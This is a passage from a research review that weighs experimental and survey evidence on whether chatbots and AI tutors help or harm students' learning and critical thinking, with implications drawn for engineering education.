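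Cheating may explain some of the immediate gain. Students in the AI group broke the rules of the first test more often, by 5.6 percentage points according to the proctors and 9.6 points according to the students themselves. Contractor and Reyes calculate that this could account for 17% to 22% of the gain. The gain falls to 0.24 SD when they exclude everyone a proctor caught, and to 0.15 SD when they exclude everyone who confessed. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so cheating does not affect the result after a week, but that result is statistically less certain.

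Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the work, but the AI group spent about 5 percentage points less of that time writing and 4 points more reading and searching. They also enjoyed the task more, by 0.58 points on a ten-point scale (control group average 5.22, p = 0.063), but did not feel more skilled.

Most of the students who used ChatGPT used it for explanations. Seven used it only to do the work for them, and their essays were 1.5 SD better than the control group's. A week later, their unaided essays were no better than anyone else's. Their test scores were lower than the control group's by then, but with seven students that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.538). As in the other experiments, the students had chosen for themselves how to use the chatbot.

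At the end of the study, Contractor and Reyes asked everyone how much AI access changes scores on the later test. Students who had worked without AI guessed that it would have added 25.5 points to their own score, more than six times the measured effect. Those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.0 points, which was close to the measured effect.

### Months and years of homework

An hour-long experiment cannot show what happens when students use chatbots all year, so Rismanchian and colleagues examined ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot and copy back the answer, with graph problems, which require students to read a plot and move things around on the screen. If students were using AI to get through their work, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to graph problems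 after ChatGPT appeared.

Over the next eleven quarters, the time college students spent learning from word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The drop was 31.3% among high-school students, with no detectable change among ten-year-olds. On a placement test that ALEKS runs for American colleges, students working unsupervised also sped up on word problems, but those working under supervision did not. This difference is hard to explain if students had simply become faster at mathematics.

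Rismanchian and colleagues then checked what students knew. In supervised placement tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% of students could previously solve a problem, a fall of that size would leave about 53% able to solve it. The estimate is based on 6,698 answers and is imprecise. The fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. AI use would push the two results in opposite directions, but a change in the curriculum or in the students would not easily do so.

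This is good indirect evidence, but the team never observed anyone using AI. The students whose study time fell were also different people from those who took the placement test, so the team could not link any one student's shortcuts to her later mistakes. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed individual students, using 30 months of marks for 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one Chinese county, where the share using generative AI rose from almost none to about 80%. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in pupils' marks after they start using AI with the change over the same months among pupils who never start. This removes the effect of any fixed difference between the two groups. The method works only if the two groups' marks would have moved in parallel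 without AI, as they did before the first group adopted it.

Six to ten months after pupils started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and each assignment took about 45 minutes instead of 64, but their marks in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. This drop of 1.4 SD is very large for education research, partly because the researchers averaged each pupil's marks over seven to nine subjects, and averages vary less than marks in a single subject. Measured against the spread within one subject, the drop is about half as large. For pupils who had used AI for at least two years, scores fell by 24% on the high-school entrance exam and 18% on the college entrance exam.

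Pupils chose when to start using AI, and they reported the date from memory or from their account records. Someone who was losing interest in school might take up AI and stop studying in the same month, and the method would count the resulting drop in marks as an effect of AI. Strömberg and colleagues answer that marks almost never collapse like this for other reasons. Only five pupils who were not using AI saw their exam scores fall by more than 20% in six months. This is a strong argument against sudden personal crises as the explanation, but a weaker one against the possibility that AI gave pupils who already disliked homework an easy way to stop doing it. Even then, the chatbot would still be part of the cause.

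About 81% of the AI users finished their homework faster than even the fastest non-users and got high marks for it, which suggests that they were copying answers. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well in exams, but this comparison probably rests mostly on pupils who had only just started using AI. *The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay highly critical of AI in schools, quotes an email from Strömberg explaining that among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, only four ever spent more than 65 minutes on their homework, roughly the average for non-users. Because hardly any long-term users kept up their old homework hours, the data cannot show what would have happened if they had. The data therefore don't support the essay's conclusion that AI is fundamentally harmful to learning, or some readers' conclusion that it is harmless for students who keep working.

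### Why the results conflict

How long people studied explains some of the disagreement. The Middlebury students were in a supervised room with little else to do, so they used the time they saved on writing to read. The Chinese pupils were at home and could stop when they finished their homework. But time does not explain the Trio result, because the programmers with the chatbot worked for about as long as the others and still learned less.

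The participants also had different goals. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and gave them lottery tickets for correct answers. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as quickly as they could, and Liu and colleagues paid people the same regardless of how well they did. In the picture-copying experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, people who had to offload but knew that a test was coming avoided nearly all of the loss that offloading otherwise caused. The Middlebury students may have done something similar. None of the chatbot experiments varied the goal while keeping the task the same, so this is only a plausible explanation.

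The type of task probably matters at least as much. The Middlebury tests covered facts and ideas, which a chatbot can explain. A student who has read a clear account of carbon capture has most of what she needs to answer a question about it. The Trio quiz required people to find faults in code, and the fractions test required them to carry out a procedure. Reading a correct solution is poor practice for either. In terms of Contractor and Reyes's model, the work that the chatbot took over was worth more to the programmers than to the essay writers.

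In every study that compared them, people who asked for explanations did better afterwards than people who asked for answers. The consistency is encouraging, but it could come from the same bias each time, since keen and able people may be more likely to ask for explanations. A better test is to change how much people rely on help and measure the effect. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) did this with logic puzzles, in which 124 adults had to put six objects in order using five clues. For 20 minutes in the middle of the session, two of the three randomised groups could press a button marked "Get AI help". Each press revealed the correct position of one object rather than opening a chatbot. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each press deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 of a point.

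People asked for help about twice as often when it was cheap, although even that difference was statistically weak. When they later worked alone, the three groups correctly placed the same number of objects. However, the group with cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had never had the help button and 87 for those with expensive help. Cheap help seems to have slowed people down somewhat without making them less accurate, and expensive help did no visible harm.

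Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved more, whereas the number of times they asked made no difference. This is consistent with the argument for trying first and asking later. But the team randomised only the price of help, so the link between time spent alone and improvement is again a correlation, and a fairly weak one.

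The delay before the test can change the result in either direction. A test taken seconds after the chatbot is removed may reflect temporary annoyance or lack of warm-up, so the fractions experiments may exaggerate the lasting harm. An immediate test can also miss damage. At Middlebury, the seven students who had ChatGPT do the work scored 0.29 SD above the control group on the first test, but the advantage was gone a week later. In China, the drop in monthly exam scores took about six months to reach its full size, and the drop in entrance exam scores took two years. Strömberg and colleagues think this is partly because pupils needed time to learn how to outsource their homework, and partly because entrance exams cover several years of material. A pupil who started using AI shortly before the exam had learned most of that material without it.

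### How much of this applies to engineering

None of these studies used problems in statics, circuits, thermodynamics or fluid mechanics. Contractor and Reyes compare their result with 14 other student experiments, which include some work in science and engineering and show an average gain of 0.19 SD. But they note that many trials in this field tested specially designed tutors.

An engineering problem set is more like the Trio tasks than the Middlebury essay. If Ines has an ordinary chatbot produce the solutions, the Trio and fractions experiments suggest that she will do worse in that exam than if she had worked alone. The ALEKS results are also relevant because most engineering exercises begin with turning a written description into equations. In the Chinese data, exam scores in science and mathematics subjects fell by 22%, though those pupils were younger than Ines and used AI without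 supervision.

The Middlebury result is a better guide to other parts of the degree, such as learning what fatigue is, why a design code includes a safety factor, and how a heat pump differs from a boiler. A chatbot that answers questions may well help with this material, provided students spend the time they save on more reading.

Losses may well be larger among engineering students than among the programmers. Most of the programmers had years of experience to help them understand the code the chatbot wrote, and a second-year student has much less. The software has also changed. The programmers had to type questions into a chat window, and some seem to have learned from working out what to ask. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents, which can carry out a whole task from a single instruction, to do more damage because the user does even less.

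But the programmers who worked alone could find and fix their mistakes quickly, because faulty code usually failed to run and produced an error message. If Ines leaves a force off her free-body diagram, she can still solve the equations and get an answer, with no error message. A chatbot that checked her diagram without redrawing it could therefore help her more than it helped the programmers.

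## Do tutoring tools and guidance on use change the result?

The programmers who asked about concepts and the adults who asked for hints with fractions chose to do so, and may have been more motivated to begin with. Contractor and Reyes identified six experiments in which researchers instead assigned the kind of help at random. In each, the researchers let some learners use AI freely and steered others towards doing the work themselves by giving them a restriction, instructions or an extra task. In four of the six, the steered learners scored higher on a later test than those who had used AI freely. They did not always outscore learners who had no AI, as a trial in Turkish high schools shows.

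### Hints in place of answers

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned high-school students to practise mathematics on an online platform with GPT-4, with a version of GPT-4 set up as a tutor, or with no AI. The students then sat an exam without AI.

Both versions ran on the same model. The ordinary version gave answers on request. The tutor was instructed to withhold direct answers, and it gave hints that teachers had designed. For example, an ordinary chatbot asked to solve 3(*x* − 2) = 12 can reply that *x* is 6, while a tutor of this kind might ask what happens if the student divides both sides by 3.

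According to Fan, ordinary GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% and lowered scores on the later exam by 17%, compared with no AI. The tutor version raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss on the exam. Contractor and Reyes put the exam effects at −0.19 SD for the ordinary version and −0.01 SD for the tutor. The 17% sounds worse than 0.19 SD because it is a share of a low average. Students without AI averaged about 31 out of 100 on the exam, and the standard deviation that Contractor and Reyes used implies a loss of about 5 points.

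Later papers report different sizes for the trial. Fan gives about one thousand students, while Contractor and Reyes count 839 across the three groups. The effect sizes are based on the 839, and the larger number may be a rounded count of everyone who enrolled. The team randomised students in clusters, and students in the same cluster tend to resemble one another, so the results are less precise than if the 839 had been randomised individually.

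The tutor removed nearly all of the harm. Its users more than doubled their practice scores but did no better in the exam than students who had practised without AI.

The experiment also withheld answers and added teachers' hints at the same time, so it cannot show whether withholding answers alone would have been enough. Fan points out that anyone who deploys a chatbot could add such a layer without building a new model. That is true of the standing instruction, which could serve a whole statics course, but writing good hints for every problem would take far more of a teacher's time.

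### A tutor and ChatGPT compared in Munich

The Technical University of Munich (TUM) has its own scaffolded programming tutor, Iris, which can see the exercise and the student's code. *Iris* (2024), an early description of the tutor, called for comparing it with a general-purpose chatbot and with no AI, using tests before and after. TUM (2025) describes a small study of this kind with 33 students, in which the three groups performed about equally well.

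Bassner and colleagues (2026) then ran a much larger trial, *Less stress, better scores, same learning*. They randomised 452 students in an introductory course to Iris, unrestricted ChatGPT or no AI for a 90-minute Java programming exercise, followed by a supervised test without AI. As Contractor and Reyes report, both AI groups did better than the control group on the exercise, but neither had learned more. After adjusting for prior knowledge, the difference in learning from the control group was −0.07 SD with Iris and −0.01 SD with ChatGPT.

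The students' experience did differ. TUM's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that both AI groups felt less frustration and mental load than the control group, but only Iris raised intrinsic motivation. It gives no effect sizes. It also warns that students' smooth progress with ChatGPT hides "less learning". The test scores do not support that claim, since ChatGPT users learned about as much as everyone else. Greater motivation might lead Iris users to practise more over a term, but a single session could not show that.

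The null result is less certain because the trial randomised 452 students but analysed only 275, a loss of 39%. For example, if struggling students were more likely to give up without AI, the remaining control group would be unusually strong, which would hide a benefit of AI. With about 90 students in each group, the trial could also easily have missed a difference between Iris and ChatGPT as large as the 0.18 SD difference between the two Turkish versions.

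### Set questions, notes and advice

Withholding answers requires control over the software. A teacher can also leave the software alone and change what students do with it.

Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning*, tried this with introductory construction topics, the only engineering material in the six experiments. Their participants were undergraduates at Michigan Technological University who had never studied the field. Everyone went through the same slides. One group then reviewed the slides again, and another put its own questions to an AI system that drew on the course material. A third group used the same system but had to work through five set requests for each topic:

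1. explain the concept in two or three simple sentences;
2. list its two or three most important points in order;
3. give a real-world example that shows its key features;
4. name a concept that students often confuse with it, and explain the difference;
5. describe the most important misconception about it, and say why it is wrong.

All three groups had the same time for review and then took a test.

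| | Slides again | AI, own questions | AI, set questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 33 | 33 | 29 |
| Multiple choice (out of 9) | 5.67 | 5.27 | 6.45 |
| Written explanations (out of 18) | 9.68 | 10.45 | 12.41 |

The differences in written explanations are very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), but those in multiple choice could be (p = 0.099). Contractor and Reyes calculate that, on the whole test, students with the set questions scored 0.78 SD higher than those who asked the AI their own questions and 0.86 SD higher than those who reread the slides. Students who asked their own questions scored only 0.09 SD higher than those who reread the slides.

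The effect would probably be smaller than 0.78 SD in a course. Students took the test straight after the review, and it asked for written explanations, which earn marks for key points, examples and distinctions. The set questions had just prompted the AI to supply these, so some students may have been repeating answers they would have forgotten a week later. Hou and colleagues also excluded everyone with incomplete answers, which removed eight of the 37 people with set questions but only four of the 37 who asked their own. If the excluded students were less careful, the remaining group with set questions would be slightly more diligent than the other group.

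Hou and colleagues based the sequence on a theory that people learn by selecting, organising and connecting ideas for themselves. Yet students use the set questions to have the AI pick the main points, rank them and find the example. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether students should do that organising themselves. It does show that a good list of questions produced better explanations than the questions novices thought of. This is useful because students new to a subject often can't tell what to ask.

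Requiring a task can also make students do the work themselves. In *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) tested note-taking in secondary schools. Contractor and Reyes report that a note-taking requirement raised the later scores of pupils who used AI by 0.13 to 0.14 SD. The gain is modest, but note-taking requires no special software.

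The cheapest option is to give students written advice, but the results conflict. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance over adoption*, found that it raised later scores by 0.22 SD. Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026), in *Does AI help or hurt learning?*, found no such benefit in an experiment with 572 students at the University of Nottingham. The students had a 15-minute Esperanto lesson and about 20 minutes of practice questions. One group could browse the web, another could also use ChatGPT, and a third had ChatGPT and a short text on how to learn with it.

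Contractor and Reyes report that the advice led the Nottingham students to paste fewer questions into ChatGPT but did not raise their marks on a 15-question exam taken without AI. Compared with the web group, students with ChatGPT alone scored 0.04 SD higher and those who also received the advice scored 0.12 SD lower, and chance could explain either difference. Both ChatGPT groups attempted fewer practice questions than the web group, so advice that reduces copying does not necessarily lead students to practise more.

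### Why steering helped in some experiments

To make the six results easier to compare, the table sets each AI group against students without AI. The last column gives the effect of steering, in SD. A dash marks a comparison that Contractor and Reyes do not report.

| Experiment | Free use vs no AI | Steered use vs no AI | Steered vs free use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: hints only | −0.19 | −0.01 | +0.18 |
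| Construction: set questions | +0.09 | +0.86 | +0.78 |
| School reading: required notes | – | – | +0.13 to +0.14 |
| Written guidance (Gallegos) | – | – | +0.22 |
| Programming: scaffolded tutor | −0.01 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Esperanto: written advice | +0.04 | −0.12 | −0.16 |

Free use of ChatGPT did harm in the Turkish experiment but no measurable harm in the programming and Esperanto experiments, so restrictions in those two had no harm to prevent. This difference can't fully explain the results, because free use was also harmless in the construction experiment and steering still helped. But the construction students had to ask about every topic from five angles, and the pupils in the reading experiment had to write notes. The Munich tutor and the Nottingham advice discouraged students from taking answers but gave them nothing else to do.

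Steering may therefore work when it prevents a real loss or adds a useful piece of study. This is a guess made after seeing six results from six different subjects, and Gallegos's result fits it poorly because written advice alone was enough in that study. Some of the pattern may also be due to chance. The Esperanto experiment, with about 190 students per group, makes a benefit of 0.18 SD from advice look unlikely, but the Munich trial does not rule out a benefit of that size from its tutor.

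Restricting access to an AI tutor more tightly does not reliably improve learning. In *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) had 334 university students in Berlin study extracts from an economics textbook. As Contractor and Reyes describe the study, an AI tutor available throughout raised exam scores by 0.34 SD over the textbook alone. When students had to read for ten minutes before they could use the tutor, the gain was 0.13 SD and could have been due to chance. This is evidence against strictly requiring students to try on their own before asking for help, at least for reading.

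Fan describes a related problem with feedback. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) compared AI comments that said what to change with comments that only prompted reflection. The odds that a student revised her work were about three times as high with the direct comments, and higher still with a mixture of both. Revising is not the same as learning, but a tutor that only asks questions can evidently leave a novice unsure what to do next. For Ines's beam, "Have you checked everything the brief asks for?" may be too vague. "Which limit in the brief have you not used yet?" directs her to the sag limit and still leaves the calculation to her.

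### The evidence from physics

None of the six experiments used physics, the school subject closest to statics and dynamics. The most prominent physics trial is *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin and colleagues, 2025). It compared a specially designed AI tutor in a university course with active learning, in which students work on problems and discuss them in class instead of mainly listening. *An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor* (2025) summarises the result as significantly greater learning gains and higher engagement with the tutor.

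Active learning is a demanding standard, so this result is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a mechanics tutor. But no group used an ordinary chatbot, so the study does not show that the tutor's restraint caused the gain. Contractor and Reyes also note that Kestin and colleagues let students choose how long to spend, so working at their own pace may have helped as much as the tutor's explanations.

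Adding AI hints to ordinary homework produced weaker results. *How students use AI feedback matters* (Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes two five-week randomised experiments with tenth-grade physics students in China. In one, students received recommended problems with AI hints. In the other, they could ask for AI help while studying, and either they or the system chose the type of feedback. Contractor and Reyes report effects of 0.03 to 0.21 SD on an end-of-term exam taken without AI, none statistically significant. An engineering course that adds a hint button to its existing problem sheets is closer to these experiments than to Kestin and colleagues' purpose-built lessons.

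### What the average of 0.19 SD measures

Contractor and Reyes compare their own result with an average gain of 0.19 SD (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29), which combines 24 estimates from 14 randomised experiments. A gain of that size would put an average student ahead of about 58% of the control group.

Each study had to have at least 50 students, a control group without AI and a test that students took unaided. The unaided test probably explains why the average is lower than some other reported averages. A review by Deng and colleagues (2025), which Fan cites, found an average gain of about 0.7 SD in performance with ChatGPT. Fan warns against treating assisted performance as learning.

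But the 14 experiments tested different tools against different alternatives. Some gave students ChatGPT or Iris, while others used a code generator for children learning Python or the Guided Learning feature of Google's Gemini in mathematics lessons in Sierra Leone. The condition about control groups excluded comparisons with active teaching methods designed for the study, such as Kestin and colleagues' classes, but the control groups still varied. Some students without AI browsed the web or reread slides, while others watched training videos or received ordinary bedside teaching in a hospital. The same chatbot would look more useful when compared with rereading slides than with bedside teaching.

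The calculation also combines results within each study before averaging across studies, so it merges the Turkish version that did harm with the one that did not, and the construction group that gained 0.86 SD with the one that gained 0.09. For a teacher deciding how students should use AI, those differences matter more than the average. The individual estimates range from −0.19 to 0.86 SD, but the confidence interval describes only uncertainty about the average, not the range of results a course might see.

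A 2026 meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no statistically significant difference in effect between disciplines, AI platforms or model versions. This doesn't justify applying an average effect to engineering, because comparisons between such broad groups of studies have little power to detect real differences. They also don't account for how students used the AI. For example, they would classify both Turkish versions as GPT-4 in mathematics.

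The 0.19 SD average is also not the effect of ordinary student use. In most of these experiments, researchers gave students AI for a learning task, often in a fixed session followed by a test. A student with three assignments due on Friday may use the same chatbot to finish early and do something else. The average excludes the large losses among Chinese pupils who used AI for homework, because nobody randomised their use.

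### With an ordinary chatbot one click away

In the experiments above, the researchers decided which tool each student used. On a real course, a student can open the department's statics tutor, read a question about where to cut the truss, and paste the problem into ChatGPT instead. None of the experiments offered students both tools and recorded which one they chose, so the evidence on which they would choose is indirect.

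Students seem to like scaffolded tutors. Most of those surveyed for *Iris* trusted it and felt comfortable asking it questions, and they were more inclined to ask it discreetly during lectures than to ask a human tutor. In the 33-student study, TUM reports, interviewees said that the tutor's limits kept their learning on track. In a four-week trial in introductory programming, described in *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026), students rated the hints as helpful, but some tried to get full solutions from the tutor. TUM also reports that the Munich students associated unrestricted ChatGPT with ease and helpfulness.

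Students' reports of their own AI use are unreliable. At Middlebury, Contractor and Reyes compared students' answers with their ChatGPT logs and found that 29% of the students with access had asked it to draft text, but only 17% said so. Delegation is probably more common when students are unsupervised. Anthropic analyzed 574,740 student conversations with its chatbot and classed about 47% as direct requests for an output with minimal engagement, according to Fan. Some of those requests, such as asking for a definition, may have been harmless, and the labels do not show what students learned.

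Ignorance is not the main obstacle either. When Contractor and Reyes asked students how AI affects learning, 69% of those who gave a reason named both a way it helps and a way it harms. In more than half of all answers, students said the effect depends on how people use AI. A student can know this and still delegate an assignment to meet a deadline. In Contractor and Reyes's model, a better tutor and a supervised exam each make students less likely to delegate. Without such an exam, the tutor may mostly attract students who would have used ChatGPT sensibly anyway.

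Letting learners decide when to ask for help also has risks. Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani (2025) compared two AI coaches in a 12-week chess programme. One gave tips only at key moments, while the other also let players ask whenever they wanted. They concluded, as in their title, that "self-regulated AI use hinders long-term learning". A tutor that doesn't give answers may still help too much if students can use it at every step. *From Co-Design to Metacognitive Laziness* (Yunus, Gay and Lee, 2025) reported signs that students in Singapore relied too much on a revision chatbot designed to teach step by step, and found no significant improvement in overall results.

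A department could test its own tutor more realistically by leaving ordinary chatbots available to everyone and giving a random half of the class the tutor as well. It would then compare the exam marks of everyone offered the tutor, including students who never opened it, with the marks of the rest. The effect would probably be smaller than in a trial that assigns each student one tool, because some students would ignore the tutor and others would stop using it as soon as it didn't give them an answer.

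## Does regular AI use weaken critical thinking?

People who rely on AI more tend to report less critical thinking, but the evidence doesn't show that AI is the cause. Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires that each person filled in once, and the questionnaires define critical thinking in different ways.

### Two ways to measure it

On a self-report scale, people describe how they think, usually by agreeing or disagreeing with statements. In a performance test, they judge arguments or data and are scored on their answers. One such test is the Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal, which universities and employers use to assess how well people draw conclusions, recognise assumptions and evaluate arguments.

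Self-reports are easy to collect, but they can be very inaccurate. In *AI与人*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, 张 (2026) cites a study of young students in the Philippines in which 63% were confident that they could recognise fake news, but only 26% could do so accurately. Some scales also include statements that have little to do with critical thinking. *The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking* used an eight-item scale that includes "I often consider the views of my parents and elders when making decisions".

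Being able to think critically differs from being inclined to. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (Zahra, He and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which the ability and the inclination were only moderately correlated. A student may know how to check a beam for sag and still not bother when a chatbot's answer looks finished. Regular AI use could weaken the ability, the inclination or both, and most questionnaires are about the inclination.

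Researchers also dispute whether critical thinking exists apart from knowledge of a field. The educational psychologist Paul Kirschner, whom 张 quotes, says it has to be analysed within a particular discipline. The article's example is a neurologist, who is not necessarily good at diagnosing heart patients. On this view, Ines catches the sag problem because she knows beams have sag limits, and a general reasoning test would reveal little about whether she could catch it.

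General tests such as Watson-Glaser assume the opposite, that some reasoning skills apply to any subject. The meta-analyses that Zahra and colleagues cite support a middle position. They found that explicit teaching improves critical thinking, but that the gains carry over to other subjects only when teachers plan for it. An engineering student could therefore become worse at questioning structural calculations without scoring any lower on a general test.

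### Trust, routine use and weaker habits

The most detailed student survey comes from Choudhuri and colleagues. Between April and June 2025, they collected usable answers from 299 students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) at five North American universities. The students rated how much they trusted AI, how routinely they used it in coursework and how far they had three habits:

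- **reflection**, which means monitoring their own understanding and noticing gaps in it;
- **need for understanding**, which means wanting to know why a method works as well as how to carry it out;
- **critical thinking**, which the team defined as openness to other views combined with scepticism about evidence and claims.

The team analysed the answers with a **structural equation model**. Since nobody can observe trust or reflection directly, the model combines each student's answers to several related questions into one score. The researchers draw arrows between the scores to show what they think influences what, and the software estimates the strength of all the arrows together. Each estimate is a **path coefficient**. If the coefficient from use to critical thinking is −0.41, the model predicts that a student whose use is one standard deviation above average will be 0.41 standard deviations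 below average in critical thinking.

Students who trusted AI more used it more routinely, with a coefficient of 0.64. Those who used it more routinely reported less of all three habits:

| Habit | Routine use → habit | Trust → routine use → habit |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | −0.66 | −0.39 |
| Need for understanding | −0.21 | −0.13 |
| Critical thinking | −0.41 | −0.26 |

The last column gives the indirect link between trust and each habit. For critical thinking, this is the product of the numbers on the two connecting arrows, 0.64 × −0.41 = −0.26. The model accounts for 65% of the variation between students in reflection, but only 19% in critical thinking and 16% in need for understanding. Most of the difference between students in critical thinking therefore has little to do with how much they use AI.

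The links were no weaker among students in the later years of their degrees or among those who had used AI for longer. Choudhuri and colleagues conclude that students can't be relied on to become careful users through experience.

They also found that students with higher **computer self-efficacy**, or confidence in using technology, reported less reflection (−0.17), need for understanding (−0.12) and critical thinking (−0.14). So did students who enjoyed technology for its own sake or were comfortable taking risks with it. This is surprising because engineering schools usually welcome all three traits. In their model, these differences arise through heavier AI use. They did not use it to test whether an hour with a chatbot harms confident students more than hesitant ones.

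The paper's figures for computer self-efficacy are also doubtful. The 95% confidence interval for the path from computer self-efficacy to AI use is 0.06 to 0.14. Multiplying even the top of that range by −0.66 gives an indirect link to reflection of about −0.09, roughly half the reported −0.17. The coefficient for need for understanding is −0.21, but its interval is 0.09 to 0.34, apparently because two minus signs are missing. The overall pattern is probably sound, since students in the top quarter for AI use had the lowest median scores on all three habits, but the exact coefficients need checking.

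### Why one survey cannot show which came first

Researchers choose the direction of each arrow. Choudhuri and colleagues drew theirs from AI use to critical thinking because theories of cognitive offloading and automation bias suggest that order. The software then estimated the strength of the link, assuming that direction was correct. In the simplest model, with one arrow between two scores, the path coefficient is their correlation, which is the same whichever way the arrow points.

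Causation could plausibly run the other way, since students who have never enjoyed questioning evidence have more reason to let a chatbot do their coursework. A third factor could also cause both, such as a heavy timetable that leaves little time for reflection and makes quick answers attractive. Choudhuri and colleagues say that their survey shows associations rather than causes, although they often write of AI's "effects".

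They suggest that the influence may run both ways, in what they call a "cognitive debt cycle". Students who delegate work get out of the habit of thinking it through, which makes the next piece of work harder to do alone, so they delegate that too. Researchers could look for this cycle by surveying the same students in September and again in May. If the cycle exists, students who used AI more in September should have lower critical thinking scores in May than others who started with similar scores. Students with weaker critical thinking in September should also have increased their AI use more than others who started with similar use. Something else could still be driving both changes, so an experiment that randomly varied students' AI use would be stronger evidence.

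### Relying on AI and being good at using it

By contrast, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *The chain mediating role of critical thinking and AI self-efficacy*, found that engineering students who were more competent at using generative AI also tended to show more critical thinking and creativity. They used the same modelling software as Choudhuri and colleagues, and their model treats competence with AI as influencing creativity through critical thinking and confidence in using AI.

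The two results are compatible because one concerns how routinely students use AI and the other how competently they use it. Suppose Ines opens a chatbot for every problem set and accepts most of what it gives her. Her classmate Tomás uses one twice a week, asks it to list the assumptions behind his beam calculation and checks them against the brief. Ines would score higher on routine use, and Tomás would probably score higher on competence. In a class full of students like these two, heavy use would be associated with less critical thinking and skilled use with more. Some students would score high on both measures, since a person can use a chatbot all the time and still use it well.

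*Artificial Intelligence Self-Efficacy, Technostress, and Critical Thinking*, a study of university students in Peru, distinguishes confidence in operating ordinary software from confidence in getting good output from AI and analysing it. It argues that students with the second kind are more likely to challenge what the AI produces. A student could be very comfortable with computers, as many engineering students are, without having learned to challenge AI output.

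But the direction of the link is uncertain for engineering students too. Using AI well includes judging the quality of its answers, so strong critical thinkers should become competent users quickly. Zhou and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence that training students to use AI would make them better thinkers.

The contrast between heavy use and skilled use doesn't explain every result either. *The Impact of Generative AI Use on Graduate Students' Research Competence* examined what students used AI for rather than how skilled they were with it. Each of the three kinds of use was associated with higher research competence. The link was strongest for developing text and weakest for technical support such as translation and programming. Graduate students already know a good deal about their subjects, which may help them judge AI's output.

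### What surveys of working adults add

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked about specific tasks rather than general habits. They recruited 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of what they had used it for. For each example, participants said whether they had thought critically and how confident they were in the AI and in their own ability to do the task.

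Participants reported thinking critically in 59% of the examples. The odds of thinking critically halved with each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale. For example, a person with a 60% chance of thinking critically about a task would have about a 43% chance if her confidence in the AI were one point higher. Each extra point of confidence in her own ability raised the odds by about 30%. Overall trust in AI made no detectable difference once the team accounted for confidence in the particular task.

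This suggests that people check AI output when they doubt it and feel able to do better. In the survey, 58 of the 319 workers said they had trouble checking AI answers, for example because they didn't know enough about the subject. Students new to a subject will have that problem more often.

The survey did not test anyone's ability. Skipping a check can also be sensible, and fifty-five participants said they hadn't thought critically because the task was trivial, such as summarising the minutes of a meeting. Participants also said most of the thinking involved took less effort with AI. Lee and colleagues point out that the AI might have supported their thinking or replaced it, or that participants might have confused critical thinking with effort in general.

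Lee and colleagues also defined critical thinking much more broadly than Choudhuri and colleagues did. They based their questions about effort on Bloom's taxonomy, which classifies learning goals from recalling facts to evaluating ideas. A worker who no longer had to look up a fact would therefore report less effort on one of the six activities that Lee and colleagues associated with critical thinking.

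*AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) is weaker evidence. Gerlich recruited 666 people in the UK through social media and found that those who used AI tools more had lower critical thinking scores. Nearly half of the participants had doctorates and only 28% were students. Younger people used AI more and scored lower, so age or experience could explain some of the link.

The measure is also hard to interpret. Gerlich drew on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, a 50-item performance test, and on self-report questions. But his entire questionnaire had 23 questions, including those on age, occupation and AI use, so participants can't have taken anything close to the full Halpern test.

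The article gives two correlations between AI use and critical thinking, −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another. The first would mean that AI use statistically accounts for about 24% of the variation in critical thinking scores, and the second about 46%. The −0.49 figure may come from a single question about evaluating sources, although the table labels it "critical thinking". Gerlich's *Correction* (2025) replaced a table that had duplicated another and says that the conclusions are unaffected. But even in the corrected article, the figures for education and critical thinking are identical to those for education and "deep thinking activities", which are supposed to be a separate measure. These problems make the article an unreliable source for the size of any effect.

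### Brain activity while writing an essay

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity while college students wrote essays. According to Choudhuri and colleagues, students who wrote with AI showed less activity in brain networks associated with creativity and cognitive control. They also remembered less afterwards and felt less ownership of their essays.

A student who has a chatbot write her paragraphs is doing less writing, so her brain should be less active in the ways that writing requires. This is a simpler explanation for the brain recordings than damage, which some people take them to show. Similarly, a person's heart rate is lower in a lift than on the stairs, but measuring it in the lift would not reveal whether a year of taking the lift every day had reduced her fitness. Evidence of lasting harm to thinking would have to come from a later task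 that everyone did without AI.

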